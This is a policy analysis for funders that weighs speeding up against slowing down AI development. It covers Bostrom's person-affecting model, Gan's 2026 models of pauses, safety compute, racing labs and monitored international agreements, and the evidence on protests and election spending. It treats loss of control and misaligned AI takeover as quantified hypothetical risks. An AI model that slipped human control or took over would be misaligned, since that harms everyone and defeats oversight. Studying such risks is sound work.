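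Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. By Bostrom's death count, the one-year delay would mean 62 million deaths but save an expected 800 million lives, while the ten-year delay would mean 620 million deaths and save an expected 80 million. Both of Barnett's judgments are therefore consistent with caring only about people alive today.

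Barnett also doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects AI to become safer in the same way. He adds that nobody can forecast effects over a billion years when experts cannot agree on the effects of housing policy over twenty years.

David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, replied that Barnett's argument works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by people. With so many possible future lives, even a tiny difference in value would outweigh 8 billion deaths. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would only postpone the loss of human control, perhaps by a period that is trivial in astronomical terms. Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that Barnett's argument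 requires this to be practically certain.

If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that people keep control for good, and their future would be 1 percent better than the AI's, then with 10²³ possible lives at stake, that chance is still worth a trillion lives in expectation. To avoid this conclusion, Barnett can say that nobody knows which future would be better, so the expected difference is zero, or he can refuse to let tiny probabilities of vast outcomes decide what to do. The first answer requires our uncertainty to balance exactly between the two futures. The second is a reasonable objection to expected-value reasoning itself, but it doesn't particularly support acceleration.

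Other replies challenge the reasoning even if only living people count:

- A commenter called titotal agreed that people learn from using a technology, but argued that they have less time to adapt when it changes very fast. Barnett's examples of aircraft and lifts are therefore better evidence against stopping AI than for speeding it up.
- Toby Tremlett raised the possibility that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon before AI can survive without people to run the power stations. Extinction would then leave no successors, and the 2003 argument would apply in full.
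- Charlie Guthmann noted that new drugs take years to win approval, and objected to treating AI's harms as unpredictable while assuming its benefits.

Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, while slowing down general-purpose models. This would suit a funder who wants cures without the danger. Barnett thinks it would achieve much less, because medicine depends on a whole economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which also needed an industry to supply liquid helium. He believes general-purpose AI is dangerous for the same reason it is useful. If he is right, the funder still has to weigh the lives saved against the added risk.

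### Objections to the 2026 model

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader used this to construct a deal in which a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. Under the simple model, this deal is worth the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, since about 240 million people survive on average in both cases. Most people would find the deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to Bostrom's gamble, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

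Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also thought killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the deal, but they do not make the gamble attractive. The reader added that the later models have the same problem. If a 50 percent risk falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the risk reaches 32 percent, although waiting a few more decades would make it much lower.

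The same reader reran the model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and found that this changed the results greatly. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, such people could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and launch at about 6 percent risk instead of 19. This is perhaps the most useful objection for a funder, because many people who reject longtermism, the view that the far future matters most, would make that sacrifice for their grandchildren.

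In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly objects that many living people, himself included, care about future generations, so a calculation that counts only their own years of life misdescribes their interests. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom had argued that the wish to protect one's grandchildren, which favours delay, roughly cancels the wish to save one's ageing parents, but this argument does not address concern for people not yet born.

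How strongly people feel about humanity's survival is partly an empirical question. In the discussion of the paper, one defender of the person-affecting view cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. But people can care less about future people and still care a great deal about whether there are any.

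Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority instead. His objection exposes a weakness in the surgery comparison, because a patient decides only for themselves, while a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for 8 billion people. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that the calculations can inform a decision whoever makes it.

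Häggström also suspects that Bostrom will let readers take away a bold recommendation to hurry, then say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom did tell readers that he does not endorse the person-affecting view overall and considers it one view among several in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which delegates for several ethical theories bargain over what to do. He conceded that people may well quote the paper in the way critics fear. A funder should therefore not cite it as a complete case for acceleration, and Bostrom writes that it supports no particular policy.

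The model also omits possibilities that matter to living people. It has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and no estimate of how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such a medical breakthrough would justify waiting much longer.

### What one day is worth

If AI ended all deaths from its first day, a year of delay would break even for living people at a little under 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. The same sum for a single day sets the 170,000 people who die each day against the 8 billion whom extinction would kill:

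170,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points

If we count only living people, one day of acceleration does more harm than good when it raises the probability of extinction by more than about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 47,000.

The exchange rate assumes that AI prevents all of the deaths, and the limit halves if it prevents only half. The calculation also assumes that the launch succeeds. If there is already a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the day gained helps in only 80 percent of cases, and the limit falls to 0.0017 points. Counting improvements in the quality of life, which the calculation ignores, would raise the limit.

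Guthmann's point about slow drug approval does not necessarily weaken the case for acceleration. If cures always arrive ten years after the AI, an AI that comes a day sooner still brings the cures a day sooner. That gain is lost only if something else, such as a shortage of laboratories or trial volunteers, determines when the cures arrive.

### What a billion dollars could speed up

A donor cannot buy a day directly, and the AI industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026. Take $500 billion a year as a round figure for the whole industry. An extra billion is 0.2 percent of that, and if progress rose in proportion to spending, it would advance the field by

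365 × 1/500 = 0.73 days

This is probably too generous. More money meets diminishing returns when chips and grid connections are scarce, and some of it displaces other investors' money. If each of these halves the effect, the billion buys 0.18 days, or a little over four hours. The result changes with the size of the industry:

| Industry spending per year | Time gained from $1 billion | Lives saved if AI ends all deaths | Added extinction risk that cancels the gain |
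|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 7.3 hours | 52,000 | 0.0006 points |
| $500 billion | 4.4 hours | 31,000 | 0.0004 points |
| $1 trillion | 2.2 hours | 16,000 | 0.0002 points |

In the middle row, the donor pays about $32,000 for each life, without adjusting for the chance that AI fails to end deaths. An investor who buys shares may get the money back with a profit, so the price per life matters less to them than whether the added risk stays below the figure in the last column. Nobody can measure a change in extinction risk of 1 in 260,000. The figures also leave out how rival laboratories react to each other's speed, which other models from 2026 include.

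Policy might offer a cheaper way to change the pace of AI. Bostrom notes that chip export controls, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would all probably slow AI, whatever their purpose. If a $100 million campaign had a 5 percent chance of removing a rule that delays AI by a month, it would bring AI forward by 1.5 days in expectation. That is eight times the effect of the billion dollars, at a tenth of the cost. The increase in risk that would cancel the benefit is also eight times larger, at about 0.003 percentage points, but still far too small to measure.

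The same billion could fund safety research instead. In the middle row, this research would save as many living people as acceleration if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.0004 percentage points.

A donor persuaded by Bostrom's model could also pay to make the late pause more likely, for example by funding tests that developers agree in advance to abide by. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year for five years, the 1.3-year pause lowers it from 39 to 20 percent. That saves about 1.5 billion expected lives, while 81 million are lost to the delay. Raising the chance of such a pause by one percentage point would therefore save about 14 million lives. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the same increase would save about 670,000 lives, and with a risk of 1 percent, the pause would lose more lives than it saved. At 5 percent, a billion dollars spent on the pause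 would save more living people than a billion spent on speed, even if it raised the chance of a pause by only 1 in 2,000.

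## What a month of slowdown is worth: the pacing models of 2026

In Bostrom's simplest model, waiting is worthwhile because safety work removes a fixed fraction of the risk each year. Economists writing in late 2026 studied in more detail how a slowdown would lower the risk and when it would help most. A funder of slowdown campaigns needs an estimate of these effects to know what a successful campaign would be worth.

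Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, developed the most detailed model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and three companion papers, all dated November 2026. Gan is the sole author and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the drafts. The four papers share one model and most of their assumed numbers, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

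### Capability, exposure and safety knowledge

Gan follows AI capability, F, from 0, where AI has fully automated software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. Progress is slow for the first year and then very fast, because compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. F rises from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months.

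The hazard rate for losing control of AI is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard, which builds up each month, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Both rise steeply with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards for every later model. Adding 0.69 to S halves them.

A lab that puts its usual 5 percent of compute into safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so raising the safety share elevenfold, to 55 percent, makes knowledge grow only 2.16 times as fast.

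During a pause the lab trains no stronger models, but the existing model remains dangerous. The cumulative hazard that a short pause saves, per month, is therefore

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start the current model is nearly harmless, with w at only 0.00235, so the first month is worth

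0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117

That month lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 1.269, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 1 − e^(−1.269), or about 72 percent. If the lab moves its idle research compute into safety during the pause, the month lowers the hazard by 0.255 and the probability falls to about 68 percent.

The table shows how the value changes with the date of the pause. The rows after the first follow from Gan's formulas.

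| Month the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of a month, usual safety research | Value if research compute moves to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 0.245 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.211 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.143 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | −0.060 |

The value of a month of slowdown turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if research compute moves to safety. By then the current model is dangerous to keep around, and less future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. If a government waits for alarming incidents before ordering a pause, the pause might therefore do harm.

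This late reversal depends on the assumption that all danger ends once AI surpasses the experts. Gan finds that if danger continues after that point, knowledge gained late can still help protect against it, so late delays can be worthwhile.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites lower figures from the forecasting team Samotsvety, which put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and from surveys of AI researchers, which report medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because only the 75 percent is conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

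If safety research removes the same fraction of hazard each month, the hazard saved shrinks in proportion to the total hazard, while the probability saved shrinks more slowly.

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Hazard saved by the first month | Probability after a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.117 | 71.9% |
| 25% | 0.024 | 23.2% |
| 10% | 0.009 | 9.2% |
| 5% | 0.004 | 4.6% |

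Someone who thinks catastrophe is a third as likely as the AI Futures Project does should still expect a month of slowdown to reduce the risk by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 using the project's own odds. On the person-affecting view, if AI would have ended all deaths, a month's delay leads to about 5 million deaths, equivalent to 0.065 percentage points of extinction risk. Even in the bottom row, the month reduces extinction risk by six times that amount, provided that losing control would kill everyone.

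The monthly gain of 0.086 in safety knowledge is a weaker input than the 75 percent. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so Gan chose 0.086 to make a 12-month pause at the start cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, but it was for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan, not the Project, treated that policy as a year's pause.

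The 0.117 therefore largely reflects the belief that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. If the pause cut the probability only to 60 percent, the same equations would give the first month a value of 0.048, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The conclusion that the first month of slowdown helps is more robust than the estimate of how much it helps. The early model is nearly harmless in this scenario, so a pause at the start lowers the total hazard if a month of research removes more than about 0.17 percent of later hazard, a fiftieth of the fitted figure. The conclusion would weaken if the first AI to automate software engineering were already dangerous.

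### More safety research without a delay

A lab can also do more safety research without slowing down, if its customers give up some of their compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) keeps capability research at half the lab's compute throughout, so every advance arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

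At that price, the lab could devote a constant 14.8 percent of its compute to safety, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The probability falls further, to 51 percent, if the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and cuts back to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. Safety knowledge gained early reduces risk over more of the later development, and customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weak. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, a similar early emphasis on safety lowers it to 14 percent.

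By the pause formula, a lab doing its usual safety research would have to pause for about eight months to remove as much hazard as the fall from 75 to 51 percent does. The compute plan does not delay cures, so it should appeal even to people who accept Bostrom's case for speed. But it also depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured. Few donors could afford to compensate a leading lab for lost sales, so they would probably have to fund efforts to secure a legal minimum for safety compute.

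Gan finds that when capability research uses more than about 64 percent of total compute, taking compute for safety from research harms customers less than taking it from the compute that serves them. This is because a small cut to research then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking the compute from research would harm customers less, though it would slow development a little.

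*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also considers a more drastic plan, in which the lab spends a year solely on safety research before following its original development path. By then its compute has quadrupled, so following the path takes an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and 8 percent if it is about 30 percent less productive. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, losing 13 percent of the value of five years' service. A company with competitors seems unlikely to volunteer for this.

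### Racing labs and a common rule

Competition makes each lab reluctant to accept a delay that would benefit them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. A lab that slows down bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only its own third of the benefit from the lower risk. It also becomes less likely to win the prize.

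Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts one only if the cut is at least 0.083. Of this higher threshold, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and 0.075 from the contest. The contest's share is so large because Gan set the contest's strength to make racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research.

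| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race and finish in 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace and the others respond | 57% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay, finishing in 69 months | 6% |

The unlimited rule is close to a ban at first, with 0.06 percent of compute going to capability research. If AI would have ended all deaths, the rule's 51-month delay would lead to about 260 million deaths, as many as would be expected from a 3.3-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. But the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent.

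When only one lab slows down, the effect is 27 percent of the common rule's, mostly because that lab stops being a source of danger. The probability would fall to about 61 percent even if the other two labs ignored the slowdown. The 18-point fall is still large, but it depends on the assumptions that each lab contributes a third of the danger and that no newcomer takes the slow lab's place.

Racing labs also undo some of the benefit of extra safety research. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if such audits raised every lab's safety share to 25 percent, the labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would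 lower it to 4 percent.

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and never react to each other, which may make restraint look harder than it is. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can keep to the pace of the threshold without government intervention. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable.

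A slowdown campaign probably makes the most difference in that middle range, where it might move the industry from one pattern to the other. If the danger is high and obvious, firms may slow down anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest systems, which is a reason to fund disclosure rules as well as limits on speed.

### Agreements between countries

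A national slowdown raises the same problem with a foreign rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that a following country is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. An agreement lets the pause last longer without the leader losing its position, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. But these figures hold only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it does not, the 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 99 percent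 in a race.

An agreement to pause becomes harder to keep as computing power grows. Neither country's AI advances during the pause, but each country gets more chips it could use to cheat. After 24 months, a follower that cheated would need 5.74 months to catch up instead of 12. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so both countries must pay for closer monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

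Cheaper inspection is therefore a plausible target for philanthropy, though the dates depend on the values Gan chose for how much the two governments care about winning and surviving. With the risks taken from the model itself, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4 when the full-speed probability is 75 percent. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that neither side could credibly threaten to restart one. At 25 percent, the agreement is worth less to both sides and lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. People who think the danger is moderate therefore have little reason to expect much from a voluntary treaty.

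### When slowing does harm

Critics of slowing AI have several different objections, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a month of standing still only adds exposure. Gan simulated several policies for this case, with the full-speed probability held at 75 percent:

| Policy | Change in the probability of catastrophe if safety research is useless |
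|---|---|
| 12-month pause from the start | −4.7 points |
| 12-month pause from month 15 | +7.7 points |
| Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute | +5.4 points |
| Making researchers use AI models 21 months old | +16.8 points |

The early pause lowers the risk even here because compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. People usually cite this stockpiled hardware as a reason not to pause. The pause adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the lab waits and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. Because the lab moves faster after the pause, a 12-month pause at the start delays the finish by only 5.2 months.

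The hardware objection concerns k, the danger of each step, which Gan assumes is the same at any speed. If the monthly danger from taking steps instead rose with the square of the speed, moving twice as fast would double the danger of each step, and a rush after the pause could cancel the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project warns of such a rush if an international agreement ends while there are unused chips.

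Another objection is that research on weak models may be of little use for understanding strong ones, which would reduce the part of m that lasts. If early knowledge keeps its full value, a year's pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the reduction is 44 points. Waiting for better models helps noticeably only if they make safety research more productive. If they triple its productivity and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but this gains only three points over pausing at once.

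A cap on monthly risk can backfire when research is weak. The lab slows down whenever its monthly risk would exceed the cap, so weaker research means a longer slowdown. With research a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, the cap delays development by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 95 percent, because a low monthly risk that lasts for years adds up to more than a high one that ends soon. With research half as productive as Gan assumes, the cap raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points if full-speed development still carries a 75 percent risk, but lowers it by 5.4 points if the weaker research has pushed the full-speed risk up to 94 percent.

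Less careful rivals add a second source of risk, which the leader's own research does little to reduce. Gan assumes that the trailing country learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Under that assumption, a monthly risk limit on the leader alone raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that makes its researchers use older models raises it to 87 percent. Both policies slow the leader most near the end, so the rival narrows the gap just as AI becomes most dangerous. A rule that fixes capability research at 5 percent of compute and safety research at 25 percent spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the probability to 41 percent. A donor who funds a slowdown could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the kind of slowdown.

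Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that advanced AI might remove, such as pandemics and wars. These belong in w. A 1 percent chance a year of some other catastrophe adds about 0.0008 a month, far less than the 0.117 that the first month of delay saves. The other dangers would need to reach about 11 percent a month to cancel that saving. For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent, the same month saves only 0.004, and other dangers of about 5 percent a year would cancel it.

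## Paying for slowdown advocacy: protests, lobbying and elections

Gan's models estimate the value of a month of slowdown. Donors can't buy a slowdown directly, but they can fund protests, lobbying or election advertisements that might make a law or agreement to slow AI more likely. The expected value of a donation is the value of the slowdown multiplied by how much the donation raises the chance of it.

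### What a $100 million campaign would have to achieve

Suppose a $100 million campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of an early one-month slowdown. In Gan's main scenario such a month lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3.1 percentage points, so the campaign lowers it by

0.01 × 3.1 = 0.031 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,200

Whether the campaign is a good use of money depends on the alternative. At the invented rate used earlier for Anthropic's investors, 0.1 points per billion dollars, $100 million of safety grants would buy 0.01 points, a third as much as the campaign. To match the grants, the campaign would have to raise the chance of the slowdown by 0.01 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.3 percentage points.

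| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Reduction from an early month | Expected reduction from the campaign | Added chance needed to match the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.1 points | 0.031 points | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points | 0.018 points | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 0.008 points | 1.3 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.004 points | 2.5 points |

The last column holds the value of grants fixed, although grants would probably also achieve less if there were less risk to remove. Counting deaths during the delay changes the results little, even on the person-affecting view. It raises the bottom figure from 2.5 to 3 points if AI would have ended all deaths and a catastrophe would kill everyone.

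A funder who thinks the risk is high can therefore justify the campaign even if it has only a very small effect on politics. But it would take hundreds of such campaigns to distinguish an effect of 1 point from one of 0.3 points.

### Dickens's model of policy and research

In 2024, a year before he checked Neyman's estimate for the Bores campaign, Dickens compared policy work with technical alignment research to decide where to donate his own money.

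Dickens compared a donation to alignment research to a vote, which changes an election only if it breaks a tie. The donation changes the outcome only if it lifts total spending from just below the cost of solving alignment to just above it. His median guess was that the solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. A donation would have been worthless if he had been sure of both figures, but he was very unsure of both, and the two ranges overlapped heavily, so a donation had some chance of raising spending past the cost.

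A simplified version shows how much depends on the overlap. Let R be the median cost divided by the median spending, and let s be the uncertainty in that ratio, measured in powers of ten. If the ratio follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of multiples, then

Chance that spending is enough = Φ(−log₁₀R / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses Dickens's medians in its first two rows, but the values of s are assumptions.

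| Median cost compared with spending | Typical error in the ratio | Chance that research succeeds | Gain from 1% more spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3-fold (s = 0.5) | 0.003% | 0.0001 points |
| 100 times | 30-fold (s = 1.5) | 9% | 0.05 points |
| Equal | 30-fold (s = 1.5) | 50% | 0.11 points |

Using his own inputs, Dickens estimated that a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to research. With somewhat more pessimistic inputs, the ratio exceeded 1,000 to 1. It fell below 1 to 1 when he set the chance of solving alignment without government help close to 50 percent.

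The simplified version gives a similar result. Suppose a policy donation has a fixed chance of success and matters only if research alone would have failed. If the ratio of policy to research is 3 to 1 in the middle row, it is about 1,300 to 1 in the top row and 0.7 to 1 in the bottom row. The ranking depends mostly on how confident the donor is that research will fail.

Dickens called his numbers made up, and he chose policy before he built the model. He said he would have changed the model if it had disagreed with him, and would have changed his mind only if no reasonable inputs had supported his choice. The 3 to 1 ratio is therefore poor evidence that policy is better. The model is more useful for showing what a person has to believe to prefer research.

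In a later review of the field, Dickens added that advocacy was short of money. By quick estimates, funding for getting safety measures adopted was less than a tenth of the funding for research, and a count based on LinkedIn profiles found three governance researchers for every advocate. He was also encouraged by SB 1047, the California safety bill, which passed the legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. By his voting analogy, extra support is worth most when the result is close, though in this case it had to persuade one person, the governor.

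### PauseAI's case for a movement

PauseAI, a federation of volunteer groups in more than fifteen countries, campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, make the case for funding it in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argue that policy experts already convince politicians in private, but politicians have no reason to act until voters demand it. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, a member of the European Parliament agreed with the group and asked for more public support.

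The organisers think a pause needs a public mandate, agreement among elites, willing governments in several major powers, a ready-to-use treaty design, and people able to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They say PauseAI can help with the mandate, the governments and the crisis response. If each of the five conditions had an independent 50 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. Raising PauseAI's three to 60 percent each would lift it to 5.4 percent. The value of PauseAI's work therefore depends on other groups helping to secure elite agreement and a treaty design.

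PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. Its organisers asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or about $3.5 million to expand faster and run paid campaigns. At the break-even rates above, a $3.5 million budget breaks even if it raises the chance of an early month of slowdown by 1 in 9,000 when the full-speed risk is 75 percent, or by 1 in 1,100 when it is 5 percent. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would build a large and effective movement in under two years, but he leaves open whether that movement would change the outcome.

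The British branch has more definite plans, which critics can check. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, hopes either to recruit 10,000 dedicated volunteers to lobby every member of Parliament or to lead a march of a million people after an AI disaster. Its largest protest, held jointly with another group in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Attendance had doubled roughly every seven months.

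At that rate a protest in February 2029 would draw about 10,000 people, and one of a million would have to wait until late 2032. One critic gave the growth a 50 percent chance of continuing, a disaster that shocks the public 10 percent, and a commitment from the government 10 percent:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 percent

PauseAI UK's director replied that the last two are linked, because a government is fairly likely to respond after a disaster. The director put the chance of the disaster at 30 percent. If "fairly likely" means 50 percent, the product is 7.5 percent, fifteen times the critic's figure. Neither figure measures the effect of a donation, since some of those people would march without PauseAI and a British commitment would not bind the United States or China.

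The director's other forecast comes closer. He gave PauseAI UK a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before transformative AI with its current budget, and a 50 percent chance with ten staff. If ten staff cost an extra £400,000 a year for three years, each added percentage point costs £40,000. That is very cheap if he is right, but he was forecasting his own organisation's success. It had only about 100 people who reliably turned up, and he counted anyone who gives five hours a month as dedicated.

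### Do protests and lobbying change policy?

Protests often happen because opinion is already changing, so a simple comparison of places with and without protests exaggerates their effect. To get round this, several economists have used counties where it rained on the day of a protest as a comparison group, since rain keeps people at home more or less at random.

Andreas Madestam and colleagues applied this method to the conservative Tea Party protests of April 2009 in *Do Political Protests Matter?* Where it rained, the Republican share of the vote at a later election was about 1.6 percentage points lower. They repeated the test with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none showed an effect as large. Pooling this result with similar studies of the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day gives an effect of 1.6 points. If researchers had left an equal number of null results unpublished,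 the pooled effect would fall to 0.8 points.

Violent protests seem to have the opposite effect. Omar Wasow, who used differences in rainfall to study protests in the 1960s, estimated that violent ones lowered the Democratic vote share among white voters by more than 5 percentage points.

The broadest study, Gethin and Pons's *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), is much less encouraging. It examined 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, looking for sudden national changes after each wave began and comparing counties with more protests to counties with fewer. Only the Black Lives Matter protests after George Floyd's murder clearly affected opinion, votes or legislation. An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, reports that online interest in the protesters' cause usually faded within two weeks. Size does not explain why the Black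 Lives Matter wave was the exception, because the 2017 Women's March was larger, drawing over 4 million people.

These findings can be reconciled. The rain studies each concern one famous movement, which researchers may have chosen because it seemed to matter, while Gethin and Pons studied every large protest wave in their period. Their county comparisons can also miss effects that spread through national news. A funder could start from their success rate of 1 in 14 and lower it, because each of those waves reached at least 220 counties, far more than any AI protest has reached.

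Gaining votes also does not guarantee a change in the law. *Defended or defunded?*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, found no effect on police budgets in the 300 largest American cities, although cutting those budgets was a central demand. The protests did lead some states to reform their police. European campaigners against genetically modified crops did win an effective halt to new approvals from 1999. They had allies in several governments, national authorities could act alone, and mad cow disease had just made people distrust official assurances about food.

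The evidence on lobbying for AI safety consists mostly of meetings and signatures. More than 60 British politicians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment. Some months later, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model. The letter may have helped, but nobody outside Google can tell. Two MPs and one lord attended a PauseAI film screening in Parliament.

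### Money in the 2026 midterms

Donors tried a more direct method in the 2026 congressional elections by funding super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees led the spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of technology money, lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

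Estimates of total spending vary by source. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and reports $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of AI. But Citation Needed puts spending by Leading the Future alone at $37.6 million, so the industry's figure is uncertain by about $10 million. Safety donors still seem to have outspent the industry, partly because Leading the Future left more than $20 million unspent.

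| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York | About $15 million for, $8.1 million against | Lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic primary, North Carolina | $1.6 million for, from Public First | Won, after leading by about 1,000 votes before a recount |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for, from Leading the Future | Lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" |

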